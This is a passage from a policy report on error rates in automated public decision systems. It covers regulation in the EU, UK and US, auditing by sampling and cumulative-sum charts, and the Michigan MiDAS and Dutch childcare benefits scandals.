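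The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is informative only if the agency also knows how often the system is wrong. A rate of 2% might be excellent for an accurate system. But if an audit finds that 68% of the system's flags are wrong and caseworkers overturn only 2% of all flags, they catch at most 3% of the wrong ones.

The agency can measure caseworkers' performance directly by slipping files with known answers into their ordinary workload. If 100 of these files contain wrong decisions, it can estimate the share that caseworkers catch to within about 10 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that caseworkers wrongly overturn fewer than 1% of correct decisions, it needs about 300 correct files with no wrongful overturns. If the system errs only once in 1,000 cases, the rate of wrongful overturns must stay below 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 correct files, again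 with none overturned. The test may overstate caseworkers' performance, because planting errors makes them more common and could keep caseworkers more alert than usual.

The agency should repeat the test, since reviewers' skills may decline. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies without AI both before and after their clinics introduced it. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

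The agency can use those measurements to apply the formula to its own staff. If caseworkers catch 20% of wrong flags and wrongly clear 1% of correct ones, reviewing flagged claims still removes about 3,900 errors a year, because so many flags are wrong. But 15,840 honest claimants would still lose their payments, so the agency could not use the review to justify stopping payments automatically.

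## What regulators require before and during use

An agency has little reason to test its own caseworkers with planted errors, or to publish the results, unless a law requires it. European, British and American law all allow systems that sometimes err to be used in serious decisions. The laws differ in what they require before such a system is used, and few require a particular error rate.

### Accuracy without a figure

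The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who gets public benefits, assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or rank emergency patients, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. The hypothetical benefits agency's system would be high-risk.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it chose beforehand. The Act therefore allows for some remaining errors, but doesn't set a limit on how many are acceptable.

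Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

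Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. The supplier of the benefits agency's system could truthfully declare that it is 98% accurate, although 68% of its flags are wrong. A regulator could reply that overall accuracy is not a relevant metric for fraud detection, but the article doesn't specify which metric is.

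None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

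Systems already in use on those dates are exempt or get more time. If a private lender starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk duties will never apply to it unless somebody significantly changes its design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A claimant whose benefits depend on an older system may wait nearly four more years for these protections.

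The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically if its failure creates no danger, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This keeps trivial features out of the high-risk category, but it gives providers a reason to understate their products' role in safety.

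### Who decides what "appropriate" means

The provider initially decides whether its risk reduction is "appropriate". For most stand-alone uses, including decisions about benefits, it also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body examines the system before it goes into use. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for when risk reduction is "appropriate", but a court would not have to adopt them.

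Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more precise. Companies don't have to follow them, but if a company meets a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had official status. It describes how a provider should organise its quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it creates a presumption of compliance only with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. A provider can therefore meet the standard and still have a system that is too inaccurate under Article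 15.

The standards on risk management and human oversight were still drafts in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards body listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The list also includes a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and international drafts on language processing and on classification. Judging by their titles, these drafts cover how to measure performance. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not mention error limits. A common method would let the benefits agency compare two suppliers, but somebody would still have to decide whether the better one was good enough.

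That decision involves weighing wrongful accusations against missed fraud, and it is questionable whether a technical committee should make it. CEN and CENELEC say that national members and other interested parties can comment on every draft. But in October 2025 they decided to publish AI standards without the usual final vote if the first round of consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They will address comments from that round only in the next version. If a charity objects that a draft ignores the harm to honest claimants, companies may be using the standard before anyone responds. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of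 EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Decisions that need a person

Another kind of law restricts decisions that a system makes alone, however accurate it is. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

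Germany's law on administrative procedure shows how a legislature can use the second exception. It lets authorities fully automate a decision only if a legal rule permits this and the decision leaves no room for discretion. An authority could therefore automate a pension that follows entirely from a birth date and a contribution record, but not a discretionary hardship payment.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

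The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also noted that otherwise the bank couldn't have told the woman how SCHUFA had calculated her score, because it didn't know, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The court left national courts to decide how heavily a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

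In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package of GDPR changes. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its position (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing text still applies.

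The United Kingdom changed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so these rules would still apply if a caseworker approved every output without reading it.

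California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing workers by AI alone. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Under those rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer with six minutes per file and a target for agreeing with the software would not meet that definition. None of these laws requires an employer or agency to show that its reviewers catch errors.

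### Approving a device and its later versions

The FDA reviews most medical AI before companies may sell it. It judges each product on the evidence for its stated use and sets no general minimum accuracy. For the eye-screening program IDx-DR, for example, it agreed on accuracy targets specific to that product. Most AI devices go through an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA can therefore accept an error rate partly because an earlier product had a similar one.

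Some software that advises clinicians is not reviewed at all. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs from the definition of a medical device if a clinician can independently check the reasons for their recommendations. The exclusion does not cover programs that analyse medical images. It depends on clinicians noticing bad advice, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they will.

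Machine-learning software is hard to approve because its makers keep improving it, and an approval covers only the version the regulator reviewed. A company that needed new permission for every update might leave a known fault in place for months. If it could change the software freely, the original evidence would soon have little bearing on the version in use. In 2022 Congress allowed a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

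A plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new camera. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and what results an update must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company doesn't need a new application to release updates that follow the plan. Any other significant change needs a new review.

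A poorly designed test can let a program get worse with each update. Suppose a plan for an eye-screening program allows each update to have a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) up to 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Comparing each update with the original version would prevent this. But a test with only 198 diseased patients, as in the IDx-DR trial, would still be too small to detect a 2-point drop reliably, because its margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points in either direction.

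### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have approached learned software more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person as part of a team, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human supervision. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels and excludes models that keep learning in service.

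Frozen models are easier to approve because a test result applies only to the version tested. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes these "learned" models from "learning" AI, which continues to change during use, and recommends gaining experience with less critical uses first.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft, but under the Omnibus the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy". Existing aviation rules limit how often physical equipment may fail catastrophically but set no failure rate for software.

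Europe currently has a path to approval for a learned system that advises a pilot about a runway, but not for one that replaces the pilot. This limit is close to the conclusion of the argument from guaranteed error, but the regulators present it as a stage in their work, and EASA plans to extend its guidance to level 3.

### Permission in stages

A regulator can also let a system start with a few cases and a lot of supervision, as Utah does with its waivers for prescribing software. In Nolla's acne pilot, physicians check every prescription for the first 500 patients, and do so in advance for the first 100. After the first 500, they check only a monthly sample.

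In the early stages, the main protection for patients is that a physician sees each case, because 100 cases are too few to measure how often a rare error occurs. If the physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate of such mistakes was below about 3%. After 500 cases without one, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

The later spot checks are better at revealing a general problem than at protecting individuals. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. A 10% sample would miss all ten errors in about one month out of three, but all 30 errors over three months only about 4% of the time. About nine in ten affected patients would still have had no check. Utah could strengthen the scheme by making each stage depend on the error rate in the previous one. Choosing acne and routine refills also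 limits the harm, because a wrong prescription for acne is less likely to be fatal than a wrong dose of insulin.

California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. It can also withdraw part of a permission, as when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. A city or state can use such restrictions without knowing a system's exact error rate, if it learns of failures quickly.

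Federal law relies more on monitoring after release. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards on equipment such as brakes and airbags, and no federal test measures how well an automated system drives. Since 2021, the road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which such a system was in use at the time or up to 30 seconds before. In June 2025 it relaxed this requirement, partly by giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

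These reports have made independent studies of Waymo possible, and they can lead NHTSA to investigate a fault. But the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, or traffic violations that don't cause a crash.

### What the rules limit

A rule can limit how often a system errs, control how people build and use it, or reduce the harm that its errors do. Most of these rules control procedure:

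| Rule | Limit on the error rate | Required procedure | Limit on the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties (not yet in force) | the provider chooses and declares it | risk management, testing, oversight | remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| GDPR Article 22 | none | a human decision, unless an exception applies | people can contest many automated decisions |
| FDA review | varies by product | evidence before sale, approved plans for changes | restrictions on how clinics may use the device |
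| Aviation | for equipment faults, not software errors | stricter development for more dangerous functions | no single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| Utah's acne pilot | none stated in the review stages | physicians check fewer cases at each stage | low-risk treatment, few patients at first |
| US crash reports | none | reports within a deadline | recalls after an investigation |

Procedural rules are popular because a legislature can write one without knowing how well future systems will perform, and an inspector can check whether a company has carried out a risk assessment. They also help with errors that nobody thought to count. But a company can complete every step and still release a system that harms many people. The benefits agency could carry out a risk assessment, appoint a supervisor and declare its system's accuracy, and the system would still flag 19,800 honest claims a year.

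### For and against a number

A numerical limit would make it harder for the agency to call that result appropriate. If a legislature capped wrongful flags at 0.5% of honest claims, the agency could wrongly flag at most 4,950 of them. Claimants could look up the limit, argue that it was too high and complain if the agency exceeded it. Under the AI Act's wording, the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable, and it earns money by judging leniently.

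A badly chosen limit, however, can let through systems it should exclude. The agency's present system errs in 2.03% of cases, so it would pass a limit of 2.5% on all errors. Companies can also meet a limit by testing on easy cases or by passing the hard ones to somebody else, which may be good or bad depending on who takes them. A generous limit gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed, and even a strict limit set in 2026 may be generous by 2028.

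The figure may also be impossible to check, as one failure in a billion hours would be for aircraft software. If a law required such a figure from makers of learned systems, honest companies would have to admit they couldn't prove it, while others might build a statistical model that produced the required answer.

These objections are strongest for systems with many uses, such as a general chatbot, where nobody can list the cases in advance or agree on what counts as an error. They are weaker for a system that does one job. An eye test looks for a specific disease, and the FDA was able to discuss targets for it. The benefits agency's system also does one job, and the caseworkers who read all its flags produce a count of the wrong ones. The agency could therefore check the 0.5% limit without a special study, as long as the caseworkers judged the claims well.

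The agency could in theory meet a limit on wrongful flags by flagging nobody, but it would be unlikely to do so because it loses money on missed fraud. Since that loss already gives the agency a reason to reduce missed fraud, the legislature mainly needs to set a numerical limit on wrongful flags, which hurt claimants.

### The duty without the records

All these rules are hard to enforce if the responsible organisation cannot find out what its system did. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that EU law is getting clearer about who must answer for a decision, but that the responsible organisation often lacks the evidence to explain it. A single refusal may involve a model from one company, software from another, documents retrieved from a third and a threshold the agency set itself. The agency may have logged the service's inputs and outputs,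 but not the model version, the instructions the model received or the processing afterwards. If the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced the refusal.

Suppose a claimant loses her payments in March and appeals in November. The agency's lawyers ask the supplier why the system flagged her. The supplier has updated the model twice since March and considers its design a trade secret. The agency is legally responsible for the decision but cannot properly defend it or find out whether the same fault affected other people.

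In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The case concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria scored her. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

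The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Logs deleted after six months would not protect a claimant who appeals after eight months, so a benefits agency should keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. Suppliers of components will have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, a breach of this supplier duty can also lead to a fine.

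Richard Sill of the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours small government, argues that agencies should be accountable for systems they buy as well as those they build (*Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, 2026). That would give an agency a reason to demand records before it signs a contract, when it still has some bargaining power. The agency could require the supplier to keep every version of the system used to decide claims, announce changes in advance and let an outside expert rerun disputed cases.

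Small agencies may not get such terms from a large supplier, and some will sign without them. A legislature could still protect claimants by putting the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency couldn't show how it decided to stop someone's payments, the payments would resume until a caseworker made a new decision on the claim.

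## Finding and correcting errors after deployment

An agency can restore a wrongly stopped payment only after somebody finds the mistake. Many of the people affected never complain, and people who wrongly receive money have no reason to. The agency therefore has to search for errors itself, or let an outsider do it, to learn how often its system is wrong and whom it has harmed.

### Judging a random sample again

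The most direct way to find errors is to have caseworkers judge a random sample of decided claims without seeing the system's answers. If they saw the answers first, automation bias could lead them to repeat the system's mistakes. The sample has to include claims the system did not flag, because any fraud it missed will be among them.

Suppose a system used to err in 1% of cases, and its operator wants to know whether the rate has doubled. The operator will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of cases it needs is

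n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]²,

or about 800. The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. In practice the operator might raise the alarm at 13 errors. A system still at 1% would make that many about 6% of the time, and one that had risen to 2% would do so about 81% of the time. At half an hour per case, the check takes 400 hours.

A simple random sample suits the hypothetical benefits agency less well. A sample of 800 claims would include only about 23 flagged claims, and most such samples would contain no missed fraud. The agency should sample flagged and unflagged claims separately. Reviewing 400 flagged claims would show that about 68% of flags are wrong, give or take 5 percentage points. Missed fraud is much harder to measure, because it makes up only one in 1,940 unflagged claims. If the agency spent 10,000 hours reviewing 20,000 unflagged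 claims, it might find ten frauds, and it could then conclude only that it misses between 230 and 890 a year.

### What appeals leave out

Counting successful appeals is much cheaper, and it can be badly misleading. Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare chance to see by how much, because it later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties. The results of the review appear in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

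| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, so an official counting successful appeals would have put the share of wrong findings at 7% at most, which was too low. An official who looked only at appealed cases would have overestimated the share. Judges upheld just 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That suggests an error rate of up to 92%, but people with strong evidence may have been more likely to appeal.

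Press reports often give MiDAS's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a partial first review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency started with cases the computer had decided alone, so the 93% does not apply to the others.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed fraud findings when employers would not supply the wage details needed to prove them, so a few of those claimants may have committed fraud.

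Appeals reveal almost nothing about errors in the claimant's favour, because hardly any claimants appeal against them. State auditors found that the same agency paid an estimated $10.2 billion during the pandemic to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible, Bridge Michigan reported.

### How MiDAS went wrong

MiDAS followed "logic trees", which are fixed chains of if-then rules, rather than learning from data. A federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It is still a useful test of audit methods, because an auditor can compare a system's decisions with the correct answers without knowing how the software made those decisions.

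The largest fault was the same kind of averaging that Robodebt used. Employers reported wages by quarter, and if they gave no weekly figures, MiDAS spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Anyone who had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest therefore appeared to have hidden earnings. This averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals analysed in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had taken some part in all 6,872 cases.

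According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days was found to have committed fraud by default. People who answered could incriminate themselves by ticking "I needed the money" as the reason they felt entitled to benefits, even if they denied giving false information. Because MiDAS searched back six years, it sent questionnaires to people who had long since moved or stopped checking their accounts. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. One woman received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

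A random sample of only 20 findings would have exposed the problem. If 70% of all findings were wrong, a reviewer would have found at least ten wrong ones in the sample about 98% of the time. However, she would have had to judge them by the law, which requires intent, and not by the agency's instructions. Staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees as the software, so a second employee following those instructions would usually have confirmed the mistake. That may be why findings that involved an investigator were still wrong so often.

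The agency also received warnings without having to look for them. Its letters often came back undelivered, and it kept writing to the same addresses. In April 2014 a judge dismissed a fraud finding as the result of "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Other judges found that the software could not read documents that claimants had faxed. Officials could not have worked out how common these faults were from the number of successful appeals, but they could have learned where to look from the judges' reasons. The agency let the computer keep deciding fraud cases for another 16 months.

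### Noticing a change

MiDAS was faulty from the start. Other systems work well for years until the cases change, which makes the tests done before release out of date. An operator can easily monitor the inputs every day, for example by tracking the share of claims filed on paper or the average reported income. Monitoring the error rate takes more work because someone has to establish the right answers.

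Operators need to monitor both the inputs and the quality of the decisions, since either can change without the other. If wages rise and every claimant's income goes up by 3%, the inputs have changed but the decisions may be as good as before. If the legislature changes who qualifies, a system trained on the old rules will start making mistakes even though the claims look the same.

A change in the mix of cases can also raise the error rate, even if the system gets no worse at any type of case. Suppose it misjudges 1% of online claims and 5% of paper claims. If the share of paper claims rises from 5% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. Retraining the whole model might be a waste of money here. The agency could send the paper claims to caseworkers instead, but it would know to do this only if it tracked the error rate for each type of claim separately.

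A cumulative-sum chart detects a lasting rise in errors sooner than a yearly audit can. Each week caseworkers judge 100 random cases afresh. At an error rate of 1% they will find one error on average, and at 2% they will find two. The operator keeps a running total, adds each week's errors, subtracts 1.5 (halfway between one and two), and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

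S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + errors in week t − 1.5).

If the caseworkers find 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2 errors over six weeks, the total goes 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 4.5, 5. With the alarm set at 5, the operator investigates in the sixth week, although none of those weeks would have looked alarming on its own. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, this chart takes about nine weeks on average to raise the alarm. At a steady 1%, it gives a false alarm roughly once in five years. A lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

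### Answers that come late or never

Some errors take months or years to discover. A lender learns only after a year or two that a borrower has defaulted, and an agency may wait as long for a court to rule. Recent decisions therefore look better than older ones, because fewer of their errors have been found. The operator should group decisions by the month the system made them and compare the groups at the same age. For example, it can compare the errors known three months after the January decisions with those known three months after the June decisions.

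Caseworkers never find out whether some decisions were right. Suppose they sample 800 claims, check 720 of them and find 12 errors, but cannot reach the other 80 claimants. The error rate among the checked claims is 1.7%, but the rate over all 800 could be anywhere from 1.5%, if the system was right about everyone they could not reach, to 11.5%, if it was wrong about all of them. The operator can't assume that the missing claims resemble the rest, because people who have lost their homes are both hard to reach and likely to have suffered from a mistake. It would be better to publish the range than only the 1.7%, and then to try harder to reach a random few of the 80, perhaps by visiting them.

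MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. When examiners later reviewed its findings, they overturned every one based on a missing reply.

### Recording failures so that somebody can use them

Once operators find an error, they can correct that one case or look for the cause. Pan and colleagues recommend a procedure from industrial engineering, the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure, its severity, the model version and the tools in use. They then find the cause, make a repair and check whether the failures become rarer. To make the repair, they can retrain the model, narrow its permissions or add a rule about which cases go to a person.

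The records also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of decisions or miles driven, because a count of failures alone doesn't give the failure rate. Pan and colleagues examined 479 "disengagements", in which test cars from four companies left self-driving mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They show that ranking the companies by number of disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

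Even a falling rate can be due to chance. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently. After the researchers allowed for this, chance could easily explain the decline. It could not easily explain the improvement at two of the other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, even after the same correction. A benefits agency that sees three good months after a software update could also mistake chance for improvement, since one bad batch of claims can produce many errors at once.

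Pan and colleagues also advise operators to document every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and to retest whatever the change may have affected. To follow this advice, the agency would run a fixed set of past claims through each updated version and restart the cumulative-sum chart, so that errors from the old version don't count against the new one.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

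Unlike MiDAS, the system that the Dutch tax authorities used against childcare benefit fraud included a model learned from data, which Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame for the false accusations. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), whose account is based largely on official documents, the model chose whom to investigate, civil servants decided who was a fraudster, and fixed rules made the consequences ruinous.

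The authorities adopted the model in 2013. It scored each application's risk of being inaccurate, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If the score was high, the authorities suspended payments while a civil servant investigated without being able to see what had produced the score.

Legislation and policy set the rules for what followed, and the government had begun tightening those rules in 2011, before the model existed. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim every payment a family had received, so poorer parents, who had received more, owed more. If the authorities labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments.

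An auditor could have found the discrimination without statistics, by reading the model's list of inputs, which included nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, partly because less intrusive methods were available. A letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, records this ruling.

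If nationality had entered indirectly, for instance through postcodes, the auditor would have needed a random sample of all applicants. The results of past investigations can't replace such a sample. Suppose 5% of applications from each of two equally large groups contain mistakes, and officials investigate 2,000 people from one group and 500 from the other. They will find about 100 applications with mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second. A model trained on these totals without the number of investigations may rate the first group as four times as risky, leading officials to investigate it even more. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, raises a related concern about a welfare model in Amsterdam trained on past investigations. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect people who were not Dutch, the model could have reproduced that bias.

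Neither check would have caught the harsh recovery rules, because a reviewer who applied them faithfully would have agreed with the outcome. An auditor also has to compare the size of the penalty with the size of the mistake. Four government advisory bodies came close to doing this in 2016 and 2017, when they warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, but the responsible politicians took years to acknowledge the scale of the affair.

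### Repairing the harm

People can challenge a decision only if notice of it reaches them. In Michigan, many claimants accused of fraud learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline for appeals had passed. Those who had chosen to be contacted by email received a general message to check their account, with no mention of fraud. If a letter is undelivered, an agency should stop collecting the debt and try another address or a telephone call.

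The notice also has to contain reasons that the person affected can answer. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had lied. A claimant could have seen the mistake at once and sent a payslip if the notice had said, "Your employer reported $6,500 for this quarter, and we assumed that you earned it evenly." Dutch parents who asked which document was missing often got no reply.

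She then needs a hearing before someone who can cancel the decision and the penalty and order a refund of any money already taken. Michigan's administrative judges had that power and used it often, but each ruling helped only one person and did not fix the software.

For that reason, an agency that loses an appeal because of a general fault should search its records for everyone else the fault may have affected. In Michigan, this could have meant listing all findings that relied on averaged wages and all those made by default after a letter came back undelivered. Officials could then have suspended collection in every listed case before reviewing any of them. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because a court may not let the people affected sue together. In one federal case, the judge accepted that many claimants had legitimate grievances but refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a class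 because MiDAS had treated them in different ways.

Repayment in Michigan took a long time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins deciding fraud cases |
| April 2014 | a judge blames a fault in MiDAS for a false finding |
| August 2015 | the agency stops letting the computer decide fraud cases |
| August 2017 | the agency completes its review and is refunding $20.8 million |
| January 2024 | a state court approves a further $20 million settlement |

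The settlement payments were due in early 2024, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than ten years after MiDAS went live. Just over 3,000 people shared the money, WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports. That is far fewer than the number of reversed findings, partly because in many cases the agency had never collected anything. To be paid, people had to return a claim form by April 2023, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). This requirement was poorly suited to people who had got into trouble by not returning an earlier form.

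To pay victims quickly, the Dutch government offered them a fixed €30,000, or more if they had lost more. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. Amnesty International objected that the scheme included no individual assessment and no compensation for the discrimination itself. Paying a flat sum early and assessing each case more fully afterwards would address some of that objection while still getting money quickly to families facing eviction, who need it most.

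### Who checks the operator

Someone other than the operator needs to be able to check for these errors, because agencies may have a financial reason not to look. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest from accused claimants grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their detection methods.

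An outside auditor needs the complete list of decided cases, flagged and unflagged, so that she can draw the sample herself. She also needs the version of the model that decided them and permission to run altered cases through it. If the score jumps when she changes only an applicant's nationality or postcode, she has found that the score depends on that detail, which no summary of accuracy would show. To test whether harmless-looking inputs stand in for ethnicity or sex, she also needs data on applicants' ethnicity and sex, kept apart from the system.

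Activity logs can also help establish whether a person or a computer made a decision. In the Michigan litigation, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against one woman. But each change of status in her file was marked "batch", which indicated an automatic step, and the changes were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Few outsiders get access to a deployed model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the one Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients only after records requests and months of negotiation. Most claimants could never do that, and Lighthouse Reports would not have obtained the model if the city had refused.

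If the operator pays the auditor, it can influence what she examines and whether anyone hears about it. She may also hope to be hired again. In Michigan, the state paid the consulting company CSG to advise on fraud detection, manage the MiDAS project and provide "independent oversight" of it. CSG had itself recommended spreading wages over the quarter when better information was lacking. Its reports on MiDAS mostly praised the system's efficiency, although they also mentioned trouble with old records. Even when a paid adviser sees real problems, she may be unable to make the client fix them. CSG had advised the agency to have examiners review the computer's decisions and to make the questionnaire clearer, but in many cases the agency did neither.

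An operator can also keep control by investigating itself and inviting others to check the procedure. The Dutch tax authority did this when it reviewed its past use of nationality to select people. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's audit service checked whether the authority had followed its plan correctly and whether its results were traceable. Such checks make careless or invented results less likely, but an investigation can follow its plan and still be too narrow. Parliament had to request that the Dutch investigation also cover selection by postcode, surname and internet address.

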